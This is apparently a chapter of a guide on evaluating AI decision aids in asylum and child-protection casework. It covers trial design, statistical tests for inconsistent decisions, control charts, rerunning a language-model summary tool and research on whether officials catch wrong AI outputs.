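Halving the effect to be detected roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A trial with 19,600 claims would be feasible for the Home Office, given its backlog, but not for a small agency. Even a large office would need about 39 years to detect a two-point effect on one nationality with 500 claims a year. With around 945 cases in each group, the Dane County study had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the overall share of signature bonds only if the change was about 5.6 points or more.

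Randomising officials requires more cases than randomising individual cases, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. If each official decides $m$ cases, the office must multiply the number of cases by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between officials. With 100 cases per official and a $\rho$ of 0.05, this factor is 5.95, so the trial would need about 58,000 cases in each group.

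Even a large sample can miss effects that cancel out. Summaries might lead officials to refuse some people they would have granted and to grant as many others, leaving the rate at 50%. The Dane County researchers found a similar pattern by sorting cases by recommendation. A summary has no recommendation, but an office that stores summaries for the control group without showing them to officials can sort cases by whether the summary omits something important. Reviewers who don't know the group or the decision could identify these cases by comparing each summary with its transcript. The office could then compare grant rates with and without the summary in those cases alone. If such cases make up a tenth of all claims and the omission lowers their grant rate from 50% to 40%, the trial would need about 3,900 claims in each group to find 390 of them.

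### Is it fair to withhold the output?

A trial denies some people help that others get. If Grimon and Mills's estimate is right, some children in their control group suffered injuries that access to the score could have prevented. This harm is serious and would be hard to justify if the county had known about the benefit beforehand.

The usual reply to concerns about withholding a tool from a control group is that nobody knows whether the tool helps until someone tests it. In Dane County, researchers detected no loss to people whose judge had no printout. The reply seems particularly strong for ACS, the Home Office's summary tool. The department reported no apparent effect on the quality of decisions, so by its account a claimant whose official works without a summary loses only some speed. If each of 9,800 control cases took the official 23 minutes longer, as in the pilot, the trial would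 take about 3,800 extra hours of staff time. That is a little over two years' work for one person, a modest amount of time for learning whether the tool changes who gets refugee status.

The case for running a trial gets weaker as evidence accumulates, so an office should decide in advance when it will examine the results and which results would make it stop the trial. The office can also give everyone the benefit eventually, as the Colorado county did when it made the score available for all families at the end of its trial. A staggered introduction does this by design.

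Claimants may also object to being in an experiment they never agreed to. Secrecy can matter for the analysis. Ben-Michael and colleagues, for example, assume that arrested people don't know whether the judge had the score, because knowing might change how they behave after release. In an asylum trial, the main result is the decision itself, so there is less reason for secrecy. The office could announce the trial publicly and, when it sends each claimant her decision, tell her whether the official had used a summary.

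## How are systematic inconsistencies across many cases found?

A trial compares averages, and an average can stay the same while similar cases end very differently. For example, an asylum office that grants 48% of claims might have one official who grants 70% and another who grants 26% of similar claims. A *systematic inconsistency* is a repeated difference in how an authority decides cases that are alike in the relevant respects. It can arise between users, groups of people, periods or software versions. Language models are another source of inconsistency, since the same model can produce different outputs from the same input.

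Each of these needs its own comparison. The examples in the table are constructed.

| Inconsistency between | Example | What an analyst can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Two officials grant 70% and 26% of similar claims | Officials who receive cases at random, or several officials' decisions on one file |
| Groups of people | Women's claims fail more often than men's on similar facts | Outcomes for each group after adjustment, appeal results, or outputs before and after changing one detail |
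| Periods or versions | The grant rate falls from 48% to 45% after a prompt change | Weekly rates and a baseline, or both versions' outputs for the same transcript |
| Runs of one model | One summary mentions the husband's cousins and the next omits them | Repeated outputs for the same transcript |

### Officials who receive cases at random

If an office hands out cases at random, every official should get about the same mix of strong and weak claims over time. TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality*, from a US organisation that analyses government records, applies this reasoning to immigration courts. Judges in the same court should have roughly similar denial rates, so the claims themselves are unlikely to explain a large difference. The comparison has four steps:

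1. Find out how the office assigns cases, and remove any that it doesn't assign at random.
2. Group the remaining decisions by official, within one office and period and preferably one nationality.
3. Leave out officials with too few decisions to give a stable rate.
4. Check whether the grant rates differ by more than chance would produce.

The office's records must therefore show who decided each case, how it reached them, the claimant's nationality and the result.

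In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) studied US asylum decisions made long before today's AI tools. Part of their data covers decisions by asylum officers in eight regional offices between 1999 and 2005, on claims from countries whose nationals often win asylum. They counted an officer as an outlier if their grant rate was more than 50% above or below the office's mean. In Region H, where the mean was 26%, this meant a rate below 13% or above 39%.

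| Regional office | Mean grant rate | Officers who were outliers |
|---|---|---|
| D | 62% | 2% |
| A | 35% | 6% |
| G | 38% | 35% |
| H | 26% | 51% |

Officers' grant rates for Chinese claims in Region H ranged from 0% to 68%. One officer there granted none of the 273 Chinese claims they decided, although the office's mean rate of 15% would have produced about 41 grants. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian claimants had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another.

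The 50% rule makes offices with high grant rates look more consistent, because it allows an officer in Region D a grant rate from 31% to 93%, but an officer in Region H only 13% to 39%. That can't explain the difference between Regions A and G, whose mean rates are close. Small caseloads are another problem, because the analysis of Chinese claims by region included officers with as few as 25 claims. At a mean grant rate of 15%, chance alone would make about one in four officers with exactly 25 claims outliers, but it doesn't explain 273 claims without a grant.

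The immigration courts also did not assign cases entirely at random. Administrators could assign some cases by hand to even out workloads, and returning cases generally went back to the judge who had first heard them. TRAC's *Latest Data from Immigration Courts* reports that in 2008 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) still found considerable differences between judges after allowing for many other factors. GAO also separately analyzed judges in the same court who handled claims from the same countries.

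Differences in grant rates do not show which judges were right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly while many other judges refuse too often. They treat an unusual rate as a reason to investigate, not as grounds for discipline.

An office could repeat the comparison before and after it introduces an AI tool, to see whether officials' grant rates move closer together or further apart. In the UK, it would be unwise to compare officials from different asylum units in this way, because the units' practices differ considerably. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), covers 15 units examined in 2025. Some banned follow-up sittings for interviews that had run out of time. One regularly used a streamlined process for granting claims, and another never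 did. In the inspector's survey, 38 of 252 decision-makers said they had used AI tools other than ACS and APS in their interviews or decisions, so an analyst who relied on the logs of those two tools could wrongly count some of them as working without AI.

### Several officials, one file

Where an office doesn't assign cases at random, it can give several officials the same case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this a *noise audit* in their book *Noise* (2021). At an insurance company they studied, two underwriters' premiums for the same case typically differed by 55%. Executives had expected a difference of about 10%.

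An asylum office could take twenty finished cases, remove the decisions and have the same ten officials decide every case without conferring. It would then calculate how often two officials disagree. If six grant a claim and four refuse it, 24 of the 45 possible pairs disagree, or 53%. The main burden is staff time. The 200 readings would take 240 hours if each took 72 minutes, the time for reviewing a transcript implied by the Home Office pilot.

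To study an AI tool, the office could show its output to a random half of a larger group of officials. Suppose twenty officials judge the file in K-2207. Of the ten without the summary, six grant the claim. All ten with the summary refuse it, because the summary suggests that the claimant lived an ordinary life in the second city. Disagreement has fallen from 53% to zero, and an office that measured only consistency would count the tool as a success. The office also needs to check whether decisions shifted toward granting or refusing, and have experienced reviewers work out from the full transcript what the decision should have been.

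A noise audit can also understate how much officials disagree in real work, because they know it is a test and may read more carefully than they would on a busy day. It overstates the disagreement if managers choose mostly difficult files.

### Comparing groups of people

An analyst can look for inconsistency between groups by comparing their outcomes and adjusting for relevant differences between their cases. The usual method is regression, which estimates the gap in outcomes between people who are alike in every other recorded respect. The analyst needs data on each person's group, the outcome and the facts that ought to affect the outcome.

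Comparisons of case outcomes can mislead if they adjust for too few factors or too many. If nobody recorded how strong each claimant's documents were, a fair difference in outcomes may look like bias. But adjusting for a factor that bias helped to produce hides part of the bias. For example, a family's number of past investigations may partly reflect how readily neighbours reported them.

Two studies of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, show how much the choice of comparison matters. Since August 2016, staff there have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report of suspected maltreatment from 1 to 20, to help decide which reports to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared these decisions with a hypothetical policy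 of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The table shows the share of children investigated under each approach, excluding reports where staff had no choice.

| Who decides | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

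Cheng and colleagues concluded that staff had reduced the disparity from 20 points to 9. Staff investigated about 2,400 fewer Black children and 400 more white children than the hypothetical policy would have, counting a child once per report. The researchers also observed and interviewed 13 staff in 2021, and attributed the reduction to staff weighing all the information in a report and allowing for the tool's limitations.

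The size of the reduction depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 15 gives the second-largest gap of any from 10 to 20, but staff decisions were less unequal than the tool's at every cut-off in that range. Cheng and colleagues had reasonable grounds for choosing 15, because the tool labels scores of 15 and above as high risk and the policy would have investigated about as many children overall as staff did. The county later sent updated data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the main results held.

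Another difficulty is that a technical fault gave staff some wrong scores until December 2017, and Cheng and colleagues analyzed the corrected scores. Those scores suit their question of what an accurate tool would have done alone. But when staff seem to have departed from the tool, they may sometimes have been following a score that the analysis doesn't contain. A log therefore has to keep the score staff saw, even if someone corrects it later.

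*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares 79,725 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced. It dismisses the comparison with the tool alone as "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral if it involved a Black child, and this gap narrowed by 3.3 points afterward. After adjustment for the details of the referral and its risk score, the earlier gap was 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1.

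One study credits staff with correcting the tool and the other credits the tool with correcting staff, but they can both be right because they use different baselines. In Cheng and colleagues' own figures, the gap shrank from 11.3 points to 9.0 when the tool was introduced, which is broadly in line with the later result. A tool that would make more unequal decisions than staff if used alone can still make staff decisions more equal, depending on when staff follow it. In Allegheny County, the highest scores trigger an investigation by default, and a supervisor has to approve any exception. The gap narrowed most among these referrals, by 6.0 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool led staff to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have missed.

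The later study also has limitations. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable. The overall gap fell sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then partly returned, though the improvement lasted among high-risk referrals. The estimated 1.7-point narrowing of the gap in removals from home is significant only at the 10% level. As with any before-and-after comparison, other changes could have contributed, although the researchers found no steady trend beforehand.

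A smaller gap also isn't necessarily fairer, because children in one group may face more danger on average. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between children with the same potential for future maltreatment, and found that it had also narrowed. They had to use later placement in foster care as a proxy for maltreatment, and bias can affect placements too. An earlier evaluation commissioned by the county, which Cheng and colleagues summarise, found that the tool had reduced the racial gap in investigation rates but had possibly widened the gap in accuracy.

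The tool may also have made staff decisions more consistent with each other. Among 29 screeners, the racial gap in investigation rates varied much less from person to person after the tool was introduced. But screeners there don't appear to receive referrals at random, so some of the earlier variation may have come from differences in the referrals they received.

### When nobody records the group

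An analyst can't compare groups that the records don't identify. In 2023, ICIBI recommended that the Home Office routinely collect data on asylum claimants' vulnerability and protected characteristics (traits such as race, sex, disability, religion and sexual orientation, on which UK law restricts discrimination). The recommendation was still outstanding during the 2025 inspection, and the department had extended its deadline to 31 March 2026. Yet the department itself had said to watch for biased outcomes for different groups when using its AI tools. Without the data, it could compare outcomes by nationality but probably not by disability, for instance.

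Collecting such data has its own risks. A gay man who has fled his country may have good reason to worry about who can see a database that records his sexuality. An office could reduce the danger by storing these details separately from the case file and letting analysts see only totals.

Partly missing data can also mislead. In the Colorado trial, Grimon and Mills report that access to the risk score reduced racial disparities, but some of their estimates count children of unknown race as white. This could make a disparity look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose an agency investigates 50% of Black children and 40% of white children. If a fifth of the children it counts as white are actually Black, the "white" rate becomes 42% and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. But if staff record race mainly during investigations, most children of unknown race were not investigated, and counting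 them as white lowers the white rate and may exaggerate the gap. An analyst should at least check whether the result holds when the children of unknown race are counted in another group or left out.

### What appeals reveal

An appeal provides an outside opinion on a decision. An office can link each appeal result to the original decision, the official, the claimant's group and the version of any AI tool, and then compare how often judges overturn refusals. However, the figures cover only people who appeal.

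Which of two units looks worse can depend on whether reversals are counted as a share of appeals or of all refusals. Suppose each unit refuses 1,000 claims. In unit A, 800 people appeal and 320 win. In unit B, 300 appeal and 150 win. Judges overturn 40% of the appealed refusals from unit A and 50% of those from unit B, but 32% of all refusals from unit A and only 15% of those from unit B. Unit B may be the better one, or its claimants may have had more trouble finding lawyers, and the appeal results don't show which. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the official made a mistake, because judges may hear evidence that the official never had.

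The Home Office has a pre-appeal unit that reviews some refusals before they reach a judge. Of the refusals it withdrew in 2024, 74% had been incorrect or partly flawed, according to ICIBI. The unit examined only a limited number of refusals and the figure covers only those it withdrew, so it can't be applied to all refusals. ICIBI also found that the Home Office had been unable to give its asylum units data on appeal outcomes since it changed its case management system. The Home Office expected to fix this by the end of 2025.

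Appeals are even less useful for checking grants, because a claimant who has won refugee status has no reason to challenge the decision. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team sampled 47 grants and found that 37 had too little evidence to support them. The sample was small, but appeals would not have exposed any of these cases. They also wouldn't reveal the problem if a summary tool led officials to grant claims they should refuse.

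### A small fall on a control chart

A *control chart* plots a rate over time with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. The office first chooses a stable period as its baseline, ideally from before it introduced the tool. With a baseline grant rate $p$ and $n$ decisions a week, the usual limits are

$$p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error, or *sigma*, measures how much a weekly rate typically varies by chance. It is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the office's usual grant rate and n is the number of decisions that week. Suppose an office grants 48% of claims and makes 400 decisions a week. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so the three-sigma limits are about 40.5% and 55.5%. The office investigates any week whose rate falls outside them.

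These limits work well for sudden, large changes. If a software fault cut the grant rate to 35%, the office would almost certainly get an alarm that week. But suppose a new version of the summary tool lowers the rate to 45% and it stays there. The weekly rate then has only about a 4% chance of falling below 40.5% in any given week, and the office would more likely than not go twelve weeks without an alarm.

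Over those twelve weeks, the office makes 4,800 decisions. The standard error for the whole period is 0.72 points, so a rate of 45% is about four standard errors below the baseline, which would hardly ever happen by chance. By the end of the period, officials have refused about 144 more people than they would have at the baseline rate.

A *cumulative sum chart* can detect a small, lasting fall sooner by adding up the weekly shortfalls. To look for a fall of 3 points, the office might ignore the first 1.5 points of each week's shortfall and carry the rest forward:

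$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + 46.5 - x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the week's grant rate in per cent and $S_t$ is the running total, which never goes below zero. The office sets the alarm at 10 points. With these invented rates, the alarm goes off in week 6, although no single week's rate comes near 40.5%.

| Week | Grant rate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.0% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 43.5% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 47.0% | 3.0 |
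| 4 | 44.0% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 45.5% | 6.5 |
| 6 | 42.5% | 10.5 |

Neither chart shows whether officials are deciding differently or the mix of claims has changed. Suppose 40% of claimants come from a country whose nationals succeed 70% of the time, and the others succeed a third of the time. The overall grant rate is then 48%. If that country's share drops to 32%, the overall rate falls to 45% even though officials treat every claim as before. A separate chart for each major nationality would avoid this problem.

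The office also has to count the same thing in the same way each week. ICIBI calculated that 54% of asylum decisions met the Home Office's quality standard in the year to October 2025, but the department calculated 62%, and inspectors could not reconcile the figures. With so much uncertainty, the office could easily miss a fall of a few percentage points on a chart of decision quality.

### False alarms from many comparisons

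Suppose an analyst tests whether grant rates changed for each of 40 nationalities after a tool arrived, accepting the usual 5% risk of a false alarm in each test. Even if the tool had no effect, the tests would flag two nationalities on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. Weekly control charts for 40 nationalities would produce five or six false alarms a year.

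The analyst can require stronger evidence from each test, for example by dividing the 5% risk of a false alarm by 40. But this makes real effects harder to detect, particularly for small nationalities. It is often better to treat an alarm as tentative and check it against the next few months of decisions. The analyst should also write down which groups to compare before looking at the results. If someone tests 40 nationalities and reports only the most striking result, readers can't judge whether it was due to chance.

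### When a change coincides with a new version

A real change that begins when new software arrives can still have another cause. In July 2025, as the APS rollout finished, the Home Office also raised its productivity targets for decision-makers. In August, it stopped using its streamlined process for adult grants, according to its response to ICIBI. If the grant rate had shifted that autumn, the department could not have determined from a chart alone which of these changes was responsible.

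The constructed log allows a better comparison. In that office, prompt version 12 replaced version 11 on 1 June. The tool writes a summary soon after each interview, but officials may decide the claim days or weeks later, so in mid-June they would be deciding some claims with version 11 summaries and others with version 12 summaries. New targets or country guidance would affect both groups of claims. If claims with version 12 summaries did worse in the same weeks, the new prompt would be a more likely cause. It still wouldn't be certain, because the claims with older summaries had waited longer and might have been more complicated.

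### Running the tool again

An office can also test the tool without involving any officials. A language model's summaries vary from run to run because it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Operators can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but small differences in how the computers process requests can still change a word and the text that follows it.

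To find out whether version 12 made the tool more likely to leave out the cousins, the office could do the following:

1. Retrieve the stored transcript, the model version and both prompts.
2. Run the tool 20 times with each prompt and keep every summary.
3. Ask reviewers who don't know which prompt produced a summary whether it explains why the claimant stayed indoors.
4. Compare the results within each version and between the two.

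Suppose 18 of the 20 summaries from version 11 mention the cousins, but only 6 of the 20 from version 12 do. The new prompt has made the omission more likely for this transcript. The office should repeat the test on many other transcripts before it draws conclusions about the tool as a whole. Version 11 also left the cousins out twice, so nobody can be certain that the claimant would have had a better summary a few days earlier.

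A fault can easily go unseen in a handful of runs. If the tool leaves out a fact in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of never seeing the omission in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a fault that occurs in 10% of runs, that chance is 59% after five runs and 12% after twenty.

Reviewers need to compare the facts in the summaries rather than the wording, because text overlap is a poor guide to whether they agree, as it is with edited drafts. Consistent summaries can still be inaccurate, since a tool could omit the cousins every time. If the supplier has retired the old model, running the transcript through its replacement tests a different tool.

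### Changing one detail

The office can use a similar test to look for differences between groups. It changes one detail that shouldn't affect the result, runs both versions of the transcript through the tool and compares the outputs. Which detail to change depends on what the tool does. A claimant's nationality is relevant to whether she needs protection, so a search tool should give different answers about different countries. But her nationality shouldn't affect whether a summary includes her reason for staying indoors.

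A single pair of runs is poor evidence. If the tool mentions the cousins in 30% of runs whatever the claimant's nationality, two runs will differ on this point 42% of the time. An analyst who ran each version once could mistake chance for discrimination. The office therefore needs to run each version many times and test many transcripts.

The edited transcript must also be consistent. If the analyst changes the country but leaves in the name of a town or a local political party, the model may respond to the contradiction. Changing all of these together avoids the contradiction, but then the analyst can't tell which detail mattered.

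Officials who read a tool's summaries may treat the two versions of a file differently even if the tool treats them alike. An office can test this by giving one version to half of a group of officials and the other version to the rest, much as Englich and her colleagues did with sentencing demands.

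## Do users notice when an AI output is wrong?

An analyst can run a summary tool twenty times on one transcript, but the official who decides the claim sees one summary and has to use the file to judge whether it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice from an AI system *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*.

Automation bias leads users to over-rely on software. They make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, such as when a benefit officer opens a fraud investigation even though bank statements in the file show it is pointless. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the software raised no alarm. People can also show *algorithm aversion*, which means disregarding software that would do better than they do, often because they have seen it make a mistake.

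### When Allegheny County displayed the wrong scores

The best evidence that users can make up for a faulty tool comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault gave child protection hotline staff wrong risk scores for many calls until December 2017. Some database queries returned zero instead of the actual number in a family's record, so the tool might count no earlier reports for a family that had several.

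*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that staff had seen with scores recalculated afterwards. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores as an experiment would be unethical. If staff had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated calls with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was right. The table shows what staff did with calls that displayed a score from 11 to 15.

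| Displayed score | Calls investigated | Investigated calls that led to services for the family |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | around 30% | 15% |

Workers were about twice as likely to investigate when the true score was higher than the one on the screen, and later outcomes suggest they were right to do so.

The workers had much more to go on than the score. They knew what the caller had said, and they could search the county's records on the family's child welfare and criminal history, which still showed the correct figures. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. Since a false zero changes nothing for a family with no history, the fault presumably distorted scores most for families with long records, which would have worried a careful worker anyway.

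A later paper with nearly the same title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, controls for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. Of the 10,946 calls it covers from after the tool was introduced, only 22% showed exactly the right score, though many of the errors were small. The fault also affected the flag on the highest-risk calls, which workers had to investigate unless a supervisor approved otherwise. The flag was missing from 1,958 of the 2,849 calls that should have had it, yet workers investigated those calls about as often as the ones where it appeared.

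The evidence on false alarms is weaker. In the 2020 paper, workers investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests they caught some of the mistakes. But the later paper reports only 41 mistaken flags, and a percentage based on 41 calls has a margin of error of about 15 points. In its regression, workers seemed more likely to investigate a wrongly flagged call than a similar call without a flag (p = 0.02, which misses the researchers' chosen 1% threshold), and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Fogliato and colleagues treat this as a hint of automation bias. Both results could be true if workers resisted the wrong flags somewhat but not completely.

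Workers could do all this without noticing that any score was wrong. They may have based their view on the call and the records and given the score little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the figures behind each score, which implies that they didn't. So user oversight probably protected many children from the effects of the fault but did not get it repaired.

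### The case against relying on users

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having someone approve each result. Others ask for human discretion, or for "meaningful" oversight by a user who understands the tool and considers all the relevant information. Green concluded that the vast majority of research showed people couldn't reliably do any of this. Police in London, for instance, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explaining an algorithm's output could make people trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

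Green acknowledges the Allegheny result as counterevidence. The review is a reasonable summary of what researchers knew in 2022, but much of its evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, which users can't check by looking up the answer. Green also says that judges typically depart from algorithmic advice in harmful ways. The later Dane County trial fits this claim poorly, since following every recommendation there would have been worse than leaving the decisions to the judge.

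Some official guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign of real oversight, but Green argues that an agency that wants many overrides because it distrusts a tool should improve the tool or stop using it, because nothing ensures that users will override the right cases. Judges in Maryland, for example, sometimes received sentencing recommendations that contained human calculation errors. According to an earlier study that Fogliato and colleagues describe, the judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low.

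Users can also miss errors when the evidence is in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They could see the whole image, along with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers chose the error rate and the order of the suggestions, so these results don't predict error rates in hospitals.

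One likely reason the results differed from Allegheny is that the AI gave radiologists an answer to the exact question they were considering. Allegheny hotline workers got a number that summarised a family's history, and they still had to decide what to do about the current call.

### Told that the AI might discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct an AI system that discriminates. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues), recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, some with a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent,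 Germans. The researchers told those using an AI which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI to the same extent, so the warning made no detectable difference. Participants who worked without AI favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women.

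Participants didn't follow the AI much, so automation bias is an unlikely explanation for this. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion. The AI's preferences still affected the results, even though users rejected much of its advice.

Participants in the experiment earned more if the applicant they chose performed well, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. A participant who went along with the generic AI might have noticed its bias but preferred the money. That would weaken the result as evidence about whether users notice bias, but real recruiters and lenders face similar incentives. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

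A more specific warning might work better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) displayed an estimate of ethnic bias beside each AI recommendation in a simulated parole task. Participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone. But the 48 participants were not professionals, and the researchers generated the bias estimates with random numbers, so the study can't show whether people would recognise a recommendation that really was biased.

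### Checking paperwork, notes and summaries

Users seem better at catching wrong outputs when they can check them against documents, one narrow question at a time. A court can issue a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, but someone should first check that the case meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for this check. People without it were less accurate than the assistant on every requirement. People who used it caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its mistakes. The study counts a case as over-reliance only if people without the assistant got it right, which sensibly leaves out mistakes users would have made anyway.

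The results are less encouraging for questions on which the AI has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes 122 such items, of which the AI got 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items it got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The paper interprets this as over-reliance, because participants adopted the wrong answers more often than not. Their accuracy on those items didn't fall, though, so many of them would probably have been wrong without help. If an office sends its uncertain cases to a human checker, the check may therefore help least where it is most needed.

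The closest parallels to asylum summaries come from medicine. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used generative AI for documentation had a mean verification rate of 70%. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, and those who had seen errors tended to check more. The survey can't show whether clinicians skipped checks out of complacency or because they sensibly concentrated on the risky passages.

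*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* analysed 147 comments from 10 physicians on AI summaries of patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, but where physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. One summary changed a patient's heart valve disease from "moderate" to "severe". Physicians can report a missing fact only if they know it from another source, so there were probably more omissions than the comments show. Physicians may at least have met the patient, whereas C14, the official in the constructed case K-2207, knows the claimant only from documents.

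### Why an override rate proves little

An office can easily count the overrides in its log, but the override rate is not a reliable measure of how well users check. Three offices could each receive 1,000 recommendations a year and override 40 of them, or 4%, even if their users differ in how well they check.

| Constructed office | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Wrong ones accepted |
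|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 40 | 0 | 160 |
| C | 40 | 2 | 38 | 38 |

A low override rate doesn't prove that a tool is good or that its users are rubber-stamping its outputs. For example, three offices could all have low override rates. Office A has a good tool and excellent users. Office B has a bad tool, and its users miss four out of five mistakes. Office C has the same tool as Office A, but the outputs its users override are almost always correct.

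High rates of disagreement are just as ambiguous. Allegheny workers declined to investigate 34% of flagged calls, and the Dane County judge departed from 24.5% of the recommendations on the printout. The tools, the decisions and the effort of disagreeing all differed, so the higher rate doesn't show that the Allegheny workers were more careful. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected advice even more often, but didn't remove the discrimination.

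It can be more useful to look at which cases users override. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites research in which a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted departures from algorithmic sentencing advice. An office that found such a pattern in its log would have good reason to read the files of the overridden cases. But it can't learn whether users catch mistakes unless it knows which outputs were wrong, for instance by planting errors.

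### What makes checking realistic

Users need time to check AI outputs. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that scarce time and productivity targets encourage officials to accept outputs routinely. Spatola, a social psychologist, also reports that people in his experiments came to rely more on tools that give direct answers than on tools that support deliberation. When the tool later gave wrong guidance, those who relied on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article is a commentary and gives no figures, but the concern applies to UK asylum casework, where the Home Office raised productivity targets just as the APS rollout finished.

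Users also need a practical way to check an output against its source. The ACS pilot summaries had no references to the transcript, so checking a single sentence could mean searching 50 pages. A page reference beside each sentence would make false statements quicker to catch. It wouldn't reveal that the summary in K-2207 left out the husband's cousins, because a missing sentence has no reference to follow.

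Users also need real authority to disagree with the AI, beyond having a "reject" button. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also wanted to know how their decisions had turned out, because otherwise they couldn't judge their own performance or the AI's. UK asylum units lacked similar feedback in 2025, when the Home Office couldn't give them data on appeal results.

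Disagreeing with an AI recommendation may take more effort than accepting it. In IPIC, the Home Office system for identifying and prioritising immigration cases, officials reportedly have to write a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. If each reason takes five minutes, an official who rejects six recommendations a day spends half an hour writing reasons, while a colleague who accepts everything spends none. Allegheny's flag created a similar imbalance because only a decision not to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. Fogliato and colleagues found their hint of automation bias where this flag applied.

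Asking users to explain overrides gives reviewers something to check and may deter careless or prejudiced overrides. An office could keep these benefits and reduce the imbalance between overriding and accepting by also asking for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances.

### Five cases a year

Even a conscientious user with enough time sees only his own cases. If an AI tool causes a wrong decision in 1 case in 50, an official who decides 250 cases a year will handle about five such cases, perhaps ten weeks apart, involving people from different countries with different stories. He has no particular reason to connect them, and he doesn't see the five or so that a colleague with the same caseload handles.

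Keeping a tally wouldn't help him much. If he decides 250 claims a year and normally grants half, a tool that turns five grants into refusals lowers his grant rate from 50% to 48%. The yearly rate typically varies by about three points by chance alone.

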